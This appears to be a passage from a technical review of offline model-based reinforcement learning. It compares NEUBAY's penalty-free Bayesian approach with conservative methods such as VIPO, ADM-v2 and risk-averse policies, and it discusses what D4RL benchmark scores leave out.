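A small penalty made almost no difference to the average D4RL score, but penalties raised the scores on some datasets substantially and lowered them on others. On hopper-medium, λ = 0.2 raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, nearly closing the gap with VIPO. On hopper-random, λ = 0.04 raised it from 24.5 to 48.2, and on one Adroit dataset, λ = 1 raised it from 20.8 to 35.9. On walker2d-medium, λ = 0.2 lowered the score from 106.4 to 77.9.

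Choosing the best of the five values of λ for each D4RL dataset would give an average of 86.8, higher than VIPO's. This average is biased upward because it uses the highest of several noisy scores (the optimizer's curse). The comparison in the table is biased the other way, against the penalised versions, because they kept the training settings that Ni and colleagues had chosen for λ = 0, and new settings might have suited them better. The sweep therefore shows that heavy penalties usually hurt this algorithm, but not that the best amount of pessimism is zero.

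The version without memory cannot adapt to what it observes over an episode, yet it did slightly better than the full agent on NeoRL. On D4RL its lower average is due to hopper-medium-replay, where the score dropped from 110.6 to 47.2. On the other 11 datasets it averaged 78.4, compared with 77.4 for the full agent. Learning during deployment therefore explains little of NEUBAY's performance on most locomotion datasets, and the long rollouts and the variety of models in training seem to matter more. Ni and colleagues suggest that uncertainty in these tasks is mild and that one observation often reveals enough about the model. But memory was essential in AntMaze, where an agent must work out the maze's layout as it moves.

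### What the benchmark scores leave out

Someone with only a fixed dataset could not reproduce these scores directly. For each D4RL dataset, Ni and colleagues tried up to 15 combinations of two training settings and reported the one whose policy performed best in the true simulator. Most work on these benchmarks, including the baselines, does the same, so the practice does not obviously favour their method or the baselines. But it is not possible in settings such as a hospital, which cannot test 15 treatment policies on patients to choose the best. Ni and colleagues leave to future work their proposal to choose settings by performance under the learned posterior instead.

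The scores also measure the mean return, which a neutral Bayesian agent maximises, so a method that gives up some of the mean for a better tail gets no credit for that tail. Reliability across training runs also matters if a designer can train and deploy only one policy. On walker2d-medium-replay, NEUBAY averaged 99.3 with a standard deviation of 19.3, while VIPO averaged 98.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the results are roughly normal, about one NEUBAY run in six would score below 80.

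Mistakes in a simulator also do little harm. A hopper that falls loses the rest of the episode's reward, but the next episode starts with an undamaged robot. With a real robot or a patient, one exploratory action could do harm that outweighs all the benefit of the information gained. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest putting the penalty back for safety-critical uses.

NEUBAY succeeds without a penalty, but it still accounts for uncertainty by using the ensemble's disagreement to determine how much to rely on imagined experience. Its value estimates are also somewhat cautious because it trains them with REDQ, a standard method that takes the lower of two randomly chosen estimates. Ni and colleagues do not count this as explicit conservatism. Replacing REDQ with SAC, another common method, lowered the D4RL average from 80.1 to 70.3.

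### Long rollouts with penalties

Long rollouts can help conservative agents too. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that much longer rollouts usually improved penalised methods if the penalty was also larger. *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extended rollouts to whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and reported the best results to date on D4RL and NeoRL. Ni and colleagues describe *ADM-v2* as concurrent work and do not use it as a baseline.

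An ordinary model predicts one step ahead and feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors accumulate. ADM-v2 directly predicts the state several steps later from a starting state and a sequence of actions. It feeds a predicted state back in only once per window of m steps. Lin, Xiao and colleagues prove a bound on the error in a policy's estimated return. This bound is tighter than an ordinary model's if the worst error within a window is below (1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γ) times the one-step error. With γ = 0.99 and m = 8, that factor is 7.7.

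The model also measures uncertainty without an ensemble. It can predict the same future state from one step back, two steps back and so on, and the spread of these predictions becomes the penalty. According to Ni and colleagues, long rollouts in ADM-v2's own tests helped most with strong penalties and could hurt with light ones. This supports NEUBAY's use of a cut-off, because an agent without a penalty has to stop when the model becomes unreliable. A penalised agent can continue because the penalty makes it less likely to be drawn to errors in uncertain regions.

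*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found a trade-off in using a penalty when training a walking policy for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. A larger λ narrowed the gap between the policy's reward in the model and its reward in simulation, but it also lowered the reward in the model. One of the two models compared in this test stayed accurate for 160 steps, while the other collapsed after the 32-step training horizon. Policies trained with the two models showed no clear difference in performance, so more accurate long predictions do not guarantee a better policy.

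*VIPO*, the strongest baseline on both locomotion benchmarks, trains its model with an extra value-consistency term, which a Bayesian agent could also use. VIPO's lead over NEUBAY therefore does not isolate the effect of pessimism.

Another conservative option is to stay close to the recorded behaviour. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park et al., 2026) trains a model of the short action sequences that appear in the data, draws candidates from it and chooses among them. This prevents the agent from exploiting the model with unfamiliar actions. With datasets of up to 100 million transitions, the method did best among offline model-based algorithms, especially on long tasks, where NEUBAY struggled most.

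### Risk and guarantees

Two other lines of conservative work have aims that these average scores do not measure. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, train a policy against an adversarial model. Ni and colleagues describe the method as extending the adversary's uncertainty set to cover aleatory as well as epistemic uncertainty. The resulting policy avoids gambles even when their odds are well known. Its tail return is the right test, so a lower mean would not show that it had failed.

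Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use pessimism to make it unlikely that they overestimate a policy's long-run average reward. Their estimate is the worst case over all models within a distance ρ of the observed transition frequencies, measured by a form of relative entropy. The probability that the estimate is too high shrinks roughly like exp(−ρn) as the number of transitions n grows. With 10,000 transitions and ρ = 0.0003, that is about 5%. They prove that for any estimate that is less conservative for large n, this probability shrinks more slowly.

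The guarantee does not require a prior, and it holds even when the data come from one continuous run of an unknown policy. Lobo and colleagues showed that a posterior mean also removes disappointment on average, but only if the prior is right. Li and colleagues' guarantee is hard to compute because their ambiguity set is not rectangular and finding the worst model is NP-hard. Their argument also concerns the return a planner can safely promise, whereas D4RL scores measure only the return the policy achieves. A firm that must commit to a minimum service level may need that promise more than a slightly higher average return.

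### Training a policy to adapt

The idea of adapting to the environment after offline training is older than NEUBAY. Ghosh and colleagues proposed the Bayesian objective for offline learning in *Offline RL Policies Should Be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022). Their algorithm, APE-V, used an ensemble of value functions instead of a posterior over models, and trained each value function conservatively by taking the lowest of several estimates. On the 11 D4RL datasets with scores for both methods, APE-V averaged 72.7 and NEUBAY 82.5, but the methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to NEUBAY's lack of conservatism. CBOP, also an earlier method, combines a posterior over models with a penalty, and its D4RL average of 79.3 is almost the same as NEUBAY's.

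In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Ni, Jain and colleagues argued that offline training should explicitly aim for adaptation whenever a policy will keep learning or adjusting after deployment. They call the resulting policy an adaptive policy prior. It needs memory, and it must sometimes try actions that the data do not cover and change course when those actions fail.

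They mainly argue that pessimism during training can be hard to undo, because a policy that avoids an action collects no evidence about it. Further training may even narrow the policy, as they note some studies have found with language models. They add that conditions can change after the data are collected, so the best recorded action may no longer be best.

Ni, Jain and colleagues consider the objection that offline training should only provide a safe starting point and leave exploration to later online learning. They accept this where online experience is plentiful, but not where it is limited or expensive. Exploration in those settings is often dangerous too, however, so they accept moderate conservatism, provided that the policy can still revise its decisions. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much pessimism to use, and the D4RL sweep suggests that a small amount often reduces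 performance only slightly.

Current benchmarks can hardly settle the matter, because they rarely test whether a policy improves with experience. One proposal is to score a policy by its total reward over several episodes in the same environment, averaged over a range of environments. This would reward an agent for exploring in the first episode if what it learned improved its performance in the rest. To test whether the exploration was worth its risks, the benchmark would also have to carry damage over from one episode to the next.
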